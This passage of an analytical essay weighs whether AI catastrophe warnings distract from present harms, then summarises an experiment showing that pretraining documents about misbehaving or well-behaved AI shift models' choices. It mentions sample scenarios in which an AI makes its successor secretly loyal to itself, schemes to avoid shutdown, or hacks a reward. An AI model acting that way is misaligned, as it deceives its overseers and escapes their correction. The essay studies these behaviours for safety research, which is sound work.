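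In three online survey experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. Participants were assigned to headlines at random, so differences between the groups should come from what they read. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

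This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, because a sample that large would probably have revealed any sizeable drop. The researchers' political views don't easily explain the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objected that Hoes had announced the findings by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom", and concluded that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result.

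But participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. Hoes was cautious about the conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Stories about extinction may also be too weak to displace other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, argue that such stories have not mobilised people for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't see themselves in the story. In their message tests, concern rose more when people read about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, even campaigners who mainly fear extinction have a reason to talk to the public about present harms.

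The public can become more worried about two dangers at once, but a foundation can't spend the same $10 million of research funding on both. Ministers' time for AI and places on conference programmes are also limited. Distraction could therefore happen among a few hundred donors and officials even if it never happened among voters.

Evidence on that question is thin and points both ways. Lazar and Nelson noted reported cuts to trust and safety teams, which distraction could explain, but companies might have made them anyway to save money. On the other hand, ethics research kept growing alongside safety research in Silva and Oduro's count. A direct test would follow individual funders and compare those that increased spending on extinction risk with similar ones that didn't, to see whether the increases came with cuts to spending on present harms.

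### Models that learn from stories about AI

A warning can also mislead by helping to bring about what it describes, an effect called performativity. This can happen unusually directly with language models, because they learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. A model that has learned to continue such texts might behave like the machines they describe.

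Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the text. For the other two, they added documents written by other AI models, which made up about 1 percent of the training text. The third version's documents showed an AI misbehaving when the stakes were high, while the fourth's showed an AI behaving well in such situations.

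The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting one. Another AI had written the questions from material on AI safety. One question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, asks the model whether it would make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

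| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about AI clearly affected the models' answers. The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents hadn't covered. The bad examples added only 6 points where the documents matched the questions and nothing elsewhere. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 percent may mean only that these models had no strong tendency either way.

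The filtered model comes closest to showing how existing writing about AI affects models, since removing that writing lowered harmful choices by 14 to 18 points. But the filter removed science fiction, news and general discussion of AI along with safety research. The experiment can't show how much of the effect, if any, comes from AI safety researchers, who have written far less about AI than novelists and journalists have.

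Companies don't release models in this raw state. Tice and colleagues gave all four the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one whose training included the good examples. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted through the further training.

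These results come from models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the best commercial ones, which answered multiple-choice questions and took no real actions. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the smaller gaps. They also didn't try the more elaborate training that leading companies now use. The AI Futures Project had published a post in July 2025 titled "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy". These results don't show that *AI 2027* has made any commercial model more dangerous.

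The results also give researchers little reason to stop publishing warnings. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. Someone has to think of the harmful action before anyone can write such a story. The questions also came from the warnings, without which the researchers would have had much less to test.

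The experiment makes it harder to use models' behaviour as evidence that early warnings were right. If a model schemes to avoid being shut down in a test that resembles a well-known story, it may have developed the behaviour researchers feared independently, or it may be imitating text it was trained on. Comparing models that were and weren't trained on such stories would help to separate these explanations. However, imitation can't explain every case of reward hacking, because the program that circled the lagoon in 2016 wasn't trained on text.
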